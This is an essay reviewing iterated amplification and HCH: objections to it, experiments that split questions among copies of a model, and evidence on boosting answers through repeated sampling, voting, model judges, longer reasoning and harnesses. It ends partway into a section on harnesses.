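In an extreme example from Christiano, Hugh's brain contains a random rule that assigns a yes or a no to every string of ones and zeros, and the only way to learn the rule's answer is to read Hugh the string, one digit per second. If each consultation with Hugh lasts an hour, nobody can learn the answer for a string of more than 3,600 digits. Neither more consultations nor greater intelligence would help, because the rule has no pattern, so its answers for short strings give no information about its answers for longer ones.

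Weather forecasting is a more ordinary case, because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until they make the forecast useless. If the errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend useful forecasts by about 20 days, but past some point, a thousand times more thought about the old measurements would add nothing. Running an experiment also often takes far less effort than deducing its result.

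One reply is that the amplified system could collect new evidence. The definition of amplification allows instruments, experiments and questions to outsiders, and the next model can learn from the results. The loop would then run only as fast as the experiments. Another reply is that people haven't drawn every conclusion from the evidence they already have. A model that drew more of them would beat the best humans without any new measurements. It wouldn't need to predict the unpredictable, because humans can't do that either.

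So the objection rules out unlimited ability from thought alone, but not ability above human level. It is weakest in mathematics, where the axioms already determine what follows from them, and strongest in fields such as medicine, where the next advance may depend on a five-year trial.

### Can many ordinary reasoners match a rare talent?

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* raises a different objection. To "epistemically dominate" a reasoner means, roughly, to be so well informed that we would never need to prefer that reasoner's beliefs. Christiano wanted HCH to epistemically dominate any simpler computation. Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who died in 1920, compiled nearly 3,900 results, and it was unclear how he had found many of them. The post accepts that explicit, step-by-step reasoning can verify his results, since later mathematicians have verified most of them,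 but expresses doubt that such reasoning could reproduce the intuitions that led him to them.

Its main example is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house, *x*, add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length.

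A commenter replied that this is less mysterious than it sounds. The two totals are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2, which rearranges to:

```
(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1
```

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians have long solved with continued fractions. The continued fraction for √2 gives the answers, and the only one in range is house 204 on a street of 288. An experienced mathematician could plausibly see the connection within a minute. Bruce Berndt, who worked through the proofs of 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step. If so, Ramanujan's flashes of insight resulted from a lot of ordinary reasoning, and distillation is supposed to produce insight of this kind.

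Another commenter thought HCH might match an AI with Ramanujan's style by working out how and why its methods succeed, but doubted that this would take only a modest multiple of the AI's computation, as Christiano had assumed. Working out an opaque method could take far more. If the computation needed grew with the square of the method's own, HCH would need a trillion steps to match a method that took a million.

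This objection is a serious problem for using HCH to supervise a more intuitive AI, but a smaller one for the claim about ability. Christiano and colleagues point out that the trained model needn't reason through the steps into which its teachers divided the problem, and may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, learned to judge board positions without anyone spelling out how. And if ordinary reasoners can verify a Ramanujan's results, they can reward a model for finding similar ones, however it finds them. The objection is therefore weakest in mathematics, the field its example comes from, and much stronger where a rare talent consists of judgement that other people can't check, such as knowing which scientific question will matter in 20 years.

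### What exactly can't be amplified?

Wei Dai, who has commented on Christiano's proposal for years, has asked what the recent history of language models implies for it. These models have trained on a large part of everything people have written, yet Dai's impression is that AI companies have improved them mainly through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, rather than by having them reason without an outside check. If so, Dai asked where the deficiency lies. It could be in language models, because of their design or training. It could be in human reasoning, in which case HCH was never going to work. Or it could be in reasoning itself, if no reasoner can reach arbitrarily high ability through repetition alone.

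The three possibilities have different consequences. If the fault is in language models, engineers might fix it. One fault suggested in the discussion was that a model has to write its thoughts down as text and doesn't learn from the task, whereas a person keeps learning while working on a problem. A limit on human reasoning would cap Christiano's version of the loop, which depends on Hugh, but wouldn't necessarily cap a loop that learns from proof checkers. A limit on reasoning itself would cap both.

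One reply blamed both a fixable fault in the models and the missing-evidence problem for HCH. It also questioned how far the history counts against the loop, because a model that trains on its own successful attempts is already learning to do quickly what it first did slowly. On that view, the companies used iterated amplification where a program could satisfy the fourth premise, rather than abandoning it.

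The companies' choice is weak evidence of a deep limit, because they would have reason to use a check that takes almost no resources even if something else also worked. Dai's question is about reaching arbitrary levels of ability, which is much harder than passing the best humans. There could be a limit that no amount of repeated reasoning gets past, and that limit could still be far above human level.

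## Splitting a question among copies of the model

Christiano's kind of amplification delegates parts of a question to copies of the model. The "any help at all" argument holds only if the combined answers are at least slightly better than those the model gives alone, which researchers can test.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues ran the whole loop on five small puzzles. They trained a model, X, to answer questions about a collection of facts, such as which points in a network have a link between them. The overseer, H, knew how to split the questions. Four processes ran side by side:

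1. H answers some questions with X's help. H asks X a subquestion, reads the reply, asks another, and after a fixed number of these gives a final answer. The system records every step.
2. A second model, H′, trains on these records. It learns to predict which subquestions H would ask and what H would conclude from the replies.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The system stores each question with its answer.
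4. X trains on the stored questions and answers, so it learns to give in one step what H′ and several calls to X produced together.

Answering with H′ is the amplification step, and training X is the distillation step. Both steps run at once, so there are no separate rounds, and X's teacher improves as X does.

H′ is meant to save the overseer's time, since learning how the overseer splits a question should take far fewer examples than learning to answer it. H′ has to keep learning throughout the run because H's next step depends on X's replies, which change as X improves.

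One of the puzzles concerns a rule, σ, that sends each item in a list to another item. Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, and 8 to 3. The question is where 1 ends up after five applications, written σ⁵(1). H splits it like this:

```
σ⁵(x) = σ(σ²(σ²(x)))
```

To find σ⁵(1), H first asks X for σ²(1), and the correct reply is 7. H then asks for σ²(7), which is 8. Finally, H looks up σ(8) and answers 3. The system answers "primitive questions" like this last one correctly from the facts, without using X, and correct answers enter the training only in this way.

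H can work out σ² and σ³ from look-ups alone, so X learns those first. H can then use them to answer powers 4 to 7. Once X has learned these, H can answer powers 8 to 15, and then, in the same way, 16 to 31 and finally 32 to 63.

Splitting the question this way saves no work if every step is written out. Fully expanding σ⁵ takes five look-ups, as many as applying the rule five times, and the same is true of every other power. Christiano and colleagues note that none of their five splits would be efficient if a computer followed it to the end. The benefit comes from X, which learns to answer even σ⁶³ in one step.

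| Puzzle | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rule | Where does an item end up after *k* applications of σ? | Apply half the steps, then the same number again, plus one more if *k* is odd | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | What is the value of a variable that depends on two earlier ones? | Find the two earlier values, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Labelled trees | Which label belongs to the tree that contains this point? | Find a point nearer the label, then ask the same question about that point | 20,000 |
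| Pattern sums | What do all the entries that fit a pattern with gaps add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point to another? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

Training started with puzzles of size 8 and moved to larger ones, up to size 64, whenever X got at least 85% of its current training answers right. X ended up about as accurate as the same model trained directly on correct answers, and needed modestly more training steps. Each question took about twice as much computation, because the system had to call H′ and X between three and ten times to produce an answer for X to learn from.

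Amplification mainly reduced the input needed from the overseer, H. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, roughly a thousand times fewer than the tens of millions of correct answers used in ordinary training. If H had been a person, 24,000 calls would have been expensive but possible.

The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can be stable. That wasn't obvious beforehand, because X learns from a teacher built partly out of X, so its mistakes could have compounded. As a precaution, H′ used a running average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one.

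The experiment is much weaker evidence about real questions. H was a hand-written program, and the researchers chose puzzles that split exactly. They could also make sure that X practised every kind of subquestion H would ask, which would be hard to do for questions about economic policy. And in all five puzzles, the right answer to a subquestion, such as the value of σ²(1), doesn't depend on the larger question. That is less true of most questions people ask each other at work.

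### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought tried splitting problems among people. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website whose mathematical puzzles require some insight and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to find how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

The first player read the problem, worked on it for ten minutes, and left notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A new player who had seen none of this then took over for ten minutes, and so on until somebody produced an answer that the website accepted. (Some retellings describe a mathematics relay with five-minute turns, which appears to be the same experiment.)

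The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, or an average of 72 minutes and about seven turns per problem. Ought estimated that one of these players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem, so the average problem received about as much work as one person would have needed to solve it.

Players spent a lot of their time catching up. One described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn to read the problem and the notes. The longest relay went through 41 players and failed, probably in part because of a mistake in a single line of code that nobody found in a ten-minute turn. Players got furthest when the person before them had left a self-contained job. In one problem about prime numbers, for example, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a player could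 do without understanding the rest.

Another participant said that the notes were mostly useless, and that a problem was usually solved when one person ignored them and did the whole thing in a single turn. A researcher who knew of the plan had similarly predicted that a 45-minute problem might be feasible, but perhaps only because the fifth player would ignore the first four and work out the answer.

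These results are discouraging, but they aren't a fair measure of what people could do with practice. Ought didn't have the same players solve the same problems alone for comparison. Most players took only a few turns, and just 25 of the 40 problems got more than five turns. Some players had begun to label their notes, cross out dead ends and spend a turn tidying up for the next player, and teams might have become much better with more practice. A relay is also an awkward test of HCH, which is a tree of people, not a chain. In 2019 Ought moved on to software that let people split tasks into a tree.

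### Wentworth's case against splitting

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay that people are bad at splitting up intellectual work. He thought anyone who had worked at a company should have expected the relay's outcome. He presented the essay as a one-sided statement of intuitions.

The evidence comes mostly from ordinary business. The owner of a firm who needs a contract knows what the firm wants, and a lawyer knows contract law. Together they have all the necessary knowledge, but Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would produce a better contract. A software designer who can't program needs an engineer, and in Wentworth's experience a designer who can program does far better than the pair. Businesses have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries but still have no general solution.

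Someone who had worked on hardware in teams of about ten gave a convincing account of why this happens. The team members constantly had to explain things to each other, until each understood a good part of the project. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm. Sometimes a problem with a chip disappeared when somebody realised that the customer needed something slightly different. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would never have found these solutions, because none of them would have known about both the laser and the algorithm.

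Wentworth accepts that plenty of work splits well, as it does in assembly lines and competitive markets, and is more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that involves the outside world. Wentworth objects to a scheme that has to split every question that comes up. A hard question has many essential parts, each of which may have to split again, and a single part that nobody can split or solve blocks every question that depends on it. If a question has 1,000 essential parts and each independently has a 99.9% chance of splitting cleanly, the chance that all of them do is about 37%.

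That calculation is too pessimistic because it allows only one way to divide the question. If one plan gets stuck, H can try another. A part that can't be split is also not a problem if a single copy can solve it whole, and copies in later rounds should be able to solve larger parts. But in Christiano's version of the loop, the new ability comes from combining answers, so if a part can't be split and no single copy can solve it, later copies won't be able to solve it either. Wentworth's objection is therefore strongest against a loop that learns only by delegation, since a model that also learns from proof checkers or experiments has another way to learn to solve such parts.

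### Do copies have a company's problems?

Wei Dai replied that economists' usual explanations of why firms are inefficient depend on conflicts of interest, which copies of one model needn't have. Companies also can't afford unlimited coordinators, whereas labour in HCH is unlimited and free. Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but thought Wentworth hadn't explained why it should fail the way companies do.

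Wentworth answered from experience that start-ups of about 20 people who mostly did want the same thing still had many coordination problems. On this view, much of the difficulty is a lack of information. It's hard to tell whose work contributed to a good result, even when nobody is trying to take credit for it. Wentworth also worried that in an enormous tree, messages that are likely to be passed upwards would crowd out true ones, without anyone intending it.

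Another participant in the discussion supported this with a story about a shared house during the Covid-19 pandemic. The housemates had shared aims and trusted each other to be honest, but they still spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Eventually they agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on, and most of the negotiating stopped.

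The story also supports the opposing view, because one good rule solved most of the problem. Another reply to Wentworth was that copies of a model could adopt such rules with very little effort. A company has to teach its way of working to every employee, so the effort grows with the number of people. If every member of the team is the same model, developers can work out one elaborate protocol for asking questions, taking notes and reporting results, and train the model on it once. Wentworth found this argument persuasive, but said that anyone relying on it should make it central to their proposal and test it.

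The same critic pointed out that a hundred rounds with two subquestions per copy would approximate a team of 2¹⁰⁰ members, which could use strategies that no human organisation could try. Wentworth was unconvinced, because organisations tend to coordinate less well as they grow, and because almost any conclusion about vastly larger ones could be defended on the grounds that we can't rule it out. The argument about protocols is much stronger, and researchers can now test it with language models.

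### Summarising a novel in pieces

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) was an early test on ordinary text, from an OpenAI project that Christiano helped to manage. The model, a version of GPT-3, could read only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. That is a few pages, and the books it trained on averaged over 100,000 words.

A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. For context, it could also see its earlier summaries from the same level. People trained it by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two the model had written. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, so they didn't need to read the book. If they had needed to, each piece of training data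 would have cost over 50 times as much.

In the final test, pairs of readers read the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model had never seen, and rated its summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6, and just over 15% scored a 5. Summaries written by people sometimes scored no higher, but they were clearly better on average. The model's summaries tended to read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single level, since mistakes accumulate from one level to the next.

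The failures are more informative than the scores. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Dividing the book better might have prevented this mistake.

Wu and colleagues also describe a problem that might remain however the book is divided. A novelist can build up love or resentment through dozens of small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. The theme is then missing from the summary at the top of the tree, even if every summary below it is good. This is a clear example of Wentworth's unsplittable part.

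The project also did not complete the full loop, because it never trained a model to summarize a whole book in one step. That would have required a model that could read the whole book at once. Models can now do this with a typical novel; OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, can take in 272,000 tokens. Newer experiments on splitting have therefore focused on much longer texts and on long chains of reasoning.

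### When it helps to see less

Extra context can mislead a model, just as missing context misled the book model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small networks of the same design on nested arithmetic that keeps only the last digit. For example, doubling 2, squaring the result and adding 1 gives 17, so the answer is 7. One network learned from the complete written working. The other learned from the same working one subproblem at a time, and saw only the current subproblem and the answers returned from smaller ones.

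Both networks solved at least 99.6% of problems no longer than those in training. When the working was 25% to 50% longer, the network given one subproblem at a time still solved 99.3%, while the other solved 24.5%. At more than five times the training length, the first network solved 76.4% and the other 9.7%.

Yang, Li and colleagues attribute the gap to shortcuts. A network with access to all the working may learn to copy a number elsewhere in it that usually equals the final answer. This works until the problems get longer and the pattern breaks. Without access to that number, a network has to learn the arithmetic.

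This result is encouraging for the loop, which repeatedly asks the model for slightly harder answers than those it has learned. But arithmetic subquestions, like those in the 2018 puzzles, can be answered without seeing the rest of the problem, since doubling 2 always gives 4. Some questions about a text do need that context. For example, whether "asking for her hand" means marriage depends on the rest of the chapter. I expect splitting to help most where subquestions can be answered on their own.

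### Every computation splits, in principle

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove that any problem a computer can solve can be split into small subquestions, each of which the model can answer without seeing the rest of the working. One of their proofs uses the fact that, at each step of a basic computer, a memory cell's contents depend only on the contents of a few cells one step earlier. So a model can find out what is in a cell at step 1,000 by asking about a few cells at step 999, and so on back to the original input.

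Each call needs only the input, a step number and the position of a cell. In a computation of a billion steps, the step number is only about 30 binary digits long. If the model had to write out the whole computation in one sequence, the sequence would grow with the number of steps.

However, the tree can have as many levels as the computation has steps, here a billion. The same subquestions may also recur an enormous number of times unless something stores the answers.

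The theorem, read literally, shows that every computable problem can be split in some way. But it does little to answer Wentworth's complaint that people can't *find* useful splits. Somebody must already have a program that solves the problem before they can break it into these steps, and the individual steps would mean nothing to a person looking at them. Yudkowsky's objection about people carrying out a program that none of them understands also applies.

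The same paper includes a well-matched experiment using Go on a 4-by-4 board. An exact solver worked out who could force a win from a position, and small networks learned to reproduce its search, either as one long record or as separate calls. The network that made separate calls reproduced the complete search for 91.8% of new positions, and the one that wrote a single record did so for 73.4%. When the test positions needed longer searches than any in training, the figures fell to 38.5% and 1.0%.

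The gap almost disappears, at 99.2% against 96.9%, if we count only whether the network named the right winner for positions of the familiar kind. With only two possible answers, a network can often get the right one by faulty reasoning. Splitting mainly improved the reasoning, which is what should matter when the searches get longer.

The paper also reports that a small model trained to split logic puzzles scored 64% on the hardest ones, while GPT-4o scored 48.8%, no better than guessing. That comparison is weaker evidence about splitting, because the researchers had taught the small model a method for solving these puzzles, while GPT-4o had only a prompt. In both experiments, as in 2018, the model learned from splits that a conventional algorithm had produced.

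### Models that choose their own splits

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, leave the splitting to the model. Their system stores the input as a variable in a programming environment and tells the model little more than the input's length and opening. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it up, send pieces to helper models and collect their replies. In the main tests, GPT-5 was the main model and the helpers were GPT-5-mini, which is smaller and cheaper. The results below are percentages, except in the last column, which gives a score out of 100 that combines accuracy and completeness.

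| Arrangement | Questions about large codebases | Research in 1,000 documents | Sorting and counting a long list | Finding matching pairs in a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the input itself | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 writes code, no helpers | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of helpers | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

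The top row makes delegation look better than it is. GPT-5 scored zero on the document research because six to eleven million tokens don't fit into its context window, and some of the codebases didn't fit either. The second row is a fairer baseline because GPT-5 can search the text with code but can't delegate. Compared with that baseline, helpers add only about three points on documents. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent that could read the documents from a file, scored 94.0.

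Helpers matter more when the model has to use nearly every line. In the sorting task, it must classify the question on each line and then count how many there are of each kind. Code can do the counting, but the classifying takes a language model. Helpers raised GPT-5's score from 36.0 to 56.0. The gain on matching pairs was also large, and it kept growing with further levels. The two tests have only 50 and 20 questions, so a difference of a few points could be luck, but these gains are larger than that. The lists fit easily into GPT-5's context window, so lack of space can't explain why it did so badly at pairs when it read the list itself.

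Adding levels can also make results worse. When Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, was in charge, the sorting score fell from 48.0 with one level of helpers to 26.0 with two. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors in its code, and when its helpers could also write code, they made the same errors. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiments with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, in which deeper recursion led to redundant calls, wrongly formatted answers and very heavy token use.

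Reasoning problems are closer than long documents to what the loop requires. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on a benchmark of long problems with interdependent parts. They ran the model without splitting, with helpers and code but no guidance, and with hints from the researchers on how to break the problems down.

| Subject | No splitting | Splitting without hints | Splitting with hints |
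|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

The overall scores improve at each step, but in mathematics and computer science GPT-5.2 did far worse when it chose its own splits than when it didn't split at all. With hints, it beat its undivided score in every subject, so good splits existed that it didn't find on its own. The big gains in logic and chess may also come partly from running code, which would have helped even without helpers.

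In mathematics, a loop built on the version without hints would have produced a teacher much worse than its student, and the next model would have learned to do worse. In Christiano's scheme the hints would come from H, so these results support keeping a person in charge of the splitting, at least for models of that generation. The benchmark also suits delegation because its problems were designed to have separate parts, unlike problems in economics or medicine.

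Models can learn to split questions better. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 selected runs in which Qwen3-Coder managed helpers and trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate them. The smaller model's scores as a manager rose by a median of 28% across the four long-text tasks, even though the training runs came from unrelated tasks. This is early support for the idea that developers can teach a protocol once and reuse it everywhere. However, the smaller model still had to call helpers, and the loop also requires a model that can do the combined work of the manager and helpers alone.

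## Improving a model's answers with more thinking, more attempts and selection

Developers can also amplify a model without dividing the question. They can let it reason for longer before it answers, ask it to revise a first attempt, or give it tools such as a code interpreter. They can also run it many times on the same question and keep the best answer. Ord and *AI 2027* mostly describe this kind of amplification.

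### Fifty attempts and a reliable checker

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one attempt is right is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If a model has a probability *p* = 0.05 of answering correctly and makes *k* = 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is about 92%. A typical batch contains two or three right answers and more than 45 wrong ones. A system that picks one answer from the batch can reach 92% accuracy if it has a reliable way to identify a right answer, such as a proof checker. Without any way to tell the answers apart, it has to choose at random and is right 5% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

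Researchers call the 92% figure *coverage*. The remaining step is *selection*, which means picking a right answer when the attempts include one.

### Taking a vote

The simplest way to select without a checker is to return the most common answer. If a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one with probability *p*, a vote among 11 independent attempts is right when at least six of them are:

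```
P(majority right) = Σ C(11, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(11 − i),   for i = 6 to 11
```

C(11, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* attempts are right. At *p* = 0.6, the vote is right about 75% of the time. At *p* = 0.4, it is right about 25% of the time, because voting favours whichever answer the model gives most often. More votes move both figures further from 50%, to about 98% and 2% with 101 votes.

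When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote with much less than half the votes if the rest are split among many wrong answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 attempts by a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. More than half the attempts were right on only 20% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on 45%.

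The vote reached that level after about 64 attempts and then stopped improving, while coverage kept rising to 88%. For nearly half the problems, the model had produced the right answer but the vote returned a different one. More attempts can't fix this, because they make the vote more likely to return the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong.

### Why the attempts aren't independent

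Both formulas assume that each attempt has an independent chance of success, and real results fall well short of what they predict. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) described 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. One run solved 29% of the problems, and all 32 together solved 46%. If GPT-5 had had a 29% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, 32 attempts would have solved almost all of them.

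| Attempts | Problems solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Extra attempts help less than a model's average success rate suggests, mainly because some problems are much harder for the model than others. If a model averages 5% because it solves half the problems 10% of the time and the other half never, fifty attempts cover about 50% of the problems, rather than the 92% expected if it had a 5% chance on every problem. Voting is limited in the same way. If a model averages 60% because it is right 90% of the time on some questions and 10% of the time on the rest, a majority vote over 11 attempts raises its score only to about 62%.

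Bay and Yearick separated this effect from another that people often confuse with it. They compared five separate sessions on the same problem and found that the model's success rate hardly changed between them. So attempts at one problem are close to statistically independent, and the first formula works if *p* is the chance of success on that particular problem. It gives wrong results when *p* is an average over problems that differ a lot.

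A second problem with voting is that wrong answers often coincide. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested the model Qwen3.5-9B on planning and found that when a wrong plan won the vote, the same plan won again on a separate run in 24 of 25 cases. Some models' answers barely vary. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) describes a test on legal documents in which Gemini-3.5-Flash gave the same answer all 12 times to each of 30 questions, so voting could not change any result.

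Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a vote among 15 models that scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of what such votes are worth. If the errors of *n* voters have an average correlation ρ, the effective number of independent votes is:

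```
n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)
```

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined nine models grading the same material. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.39, which makes their nine votes worth slightly more than two independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

An obvious remedy is to make the attempts less alike. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this in a mathematics competition with 50 olympiad-level problems. In some of its eight attempts, the model was told to start with small cases, work backwards, or classify the problem first. It solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs with the ordinary prompt, and 40, 40 and 38 with three mixtures of prompts. A smaller model from the same family averaged 31, a far bigger difference than any change of prompt made.

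Nitarach explains the failure by saying that random variation had already made the attempts as different as they could be, and cites negative correlations between them. Those correlations don't support the explanation, because the formula used gives −1/(*N* − 1) for any problem with *N* attempts, some right and some wrong, whatever the votes are. The negative values therefore carry no information about the model. The scores are still a fair reason to doubt that clever prompting can improve the result of a vote.

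### Choosing with an imperfect judge

A judge that understands something about the answers can choose between them better than a count can. The most thorough recent test, *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, May 2026), ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small and cheap model, eight times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real software. Models acting as critics first rejected repairs that looked wrong. Other model calls then compared the remaining repairs two at a time, and the system submitted the one that won the most comparisons. Hidden tests decide whether a repair works, and the selection system never saw their results.

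The table gives percentages of tasks solved. The last column shows how much of the gap between a single attempt and perfect selection the system closed.

| Task and model | One attempt | With selection | At least one right | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 78% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 48.8 | 71.2 | 75.0 | 85% |
| Hard formal proofs | 19.5 | 25.0 | 32.3 | 43% |
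| Software repair, Qwen3.6-27B | about 63 | 67.0 | 79.2 | 24% |
| The same repairs, judge also sees the surrounding code | about 63 | 69.6 | 79.2 | 40% |

The first two rows are encouraging for the loop because they show large gains without access to the final check. The result for formal proofs could be due to chance. The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because the repairs were identical and only the judge's information changed. Better information improved the judge's selection, but the judge still missed most of the available improvement.

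Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that a judge only needs to be better than chance. If it prefers the right answer of a pair with probability ½ + σ, the majority of *r* independent judgements is wrong with probability at most e^(−2*r*σ²), which shrinks towards zero as *r* grows. This is the voting argument applied to judgements instead of answers, and it also assumes independence. In practice, one judgement per pair took the software score to 75.5%, three took it to 76.2%, and further judging added almost nothing, probably because a judge that misreads a repair once is likely to misread it again.

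The theorem also doesn't help when every attempt is wrong. Of the tasks the GPT-5.4 nano system still failed, 89% had no working repair among the eight attempts. Doubling the attempts to 16 raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%. At that point, neither a better judge nor more attempts would help much, and the model has to produce different answers.

### Longer reasoning and larger budgets

Longer reasoning can reach answers that repeated short attempts miss, because later steps build on earlier ones. Some problems require long reasoning. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, in puzzles of adjustable size, the length of successful reasoning grows roughly as a power of the puzzle's size.

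In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much extra inference compute helps current systems. They tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks. The models could work for millions of tokens, summarise their earlier work when it got too long, and submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity from raising the usual budget to a much larger one.

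| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

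Token budgets matter in software too, but the gains there were small because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from one to ten million tokens raised software scores by about 25%. On HealthBench, the usual budget was tiny, yet using over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra work helps where a model can check itself, for instance by running its code, and does little where feedback is weak or absent.

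Repeated submissions also help more when the model is told whether each answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Even the smaller gain relies on generous scoring, since McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if *any* submission was right. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then revised it into a worse one.

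Where larger budgets do help, the gains tend to come slowly. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so steady progress requires exponentially growing budgets. This is roughly what one would expect if tasks vary widely in difficulty and each larger budget makes some more of them solvable. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that gains flatten at much larger budgets for olympiad-style problems than for school mathematics.

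Too much thinking can make a model's answers worse. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes accuracy rising and then falling as reasoning gets longer, possibly because the model keeps revising correct answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues wrote questions to provoke this problem. In one, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, followed by some irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and has to say how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but was only 85% to 90% accurate when it reasoned at length.

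With five distracting sentences added to each question, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70% for the shortest of its five answers and 30% for the longest. An answer may be long because the model was already confused, however, and R1's accuracy didn't fall in this way when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves. They also saw no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Longer reasoning does sometimes reduce accuracy, but the effect seems to depend on the question, so a loop that always copied the longest reasoning would sometimes train the model on mistakes.

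### Putting code around the model

Tools can help with problems that no number of attempts would solve. In Epoch AI's collection of FrontierMath runs, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, and it was the only model there that could search the web.

A *harness* is the program around a model that prepares its questions, gives it tools and processes its answers. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (August 2026), Qian, Zhao and colleagues asked various models to build harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini. The task was to answer 3,900 questions about what people in a story know, want or believe, for example where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. Each builder got 195 examples with correct answers and could test and revise its harness before submitting it.

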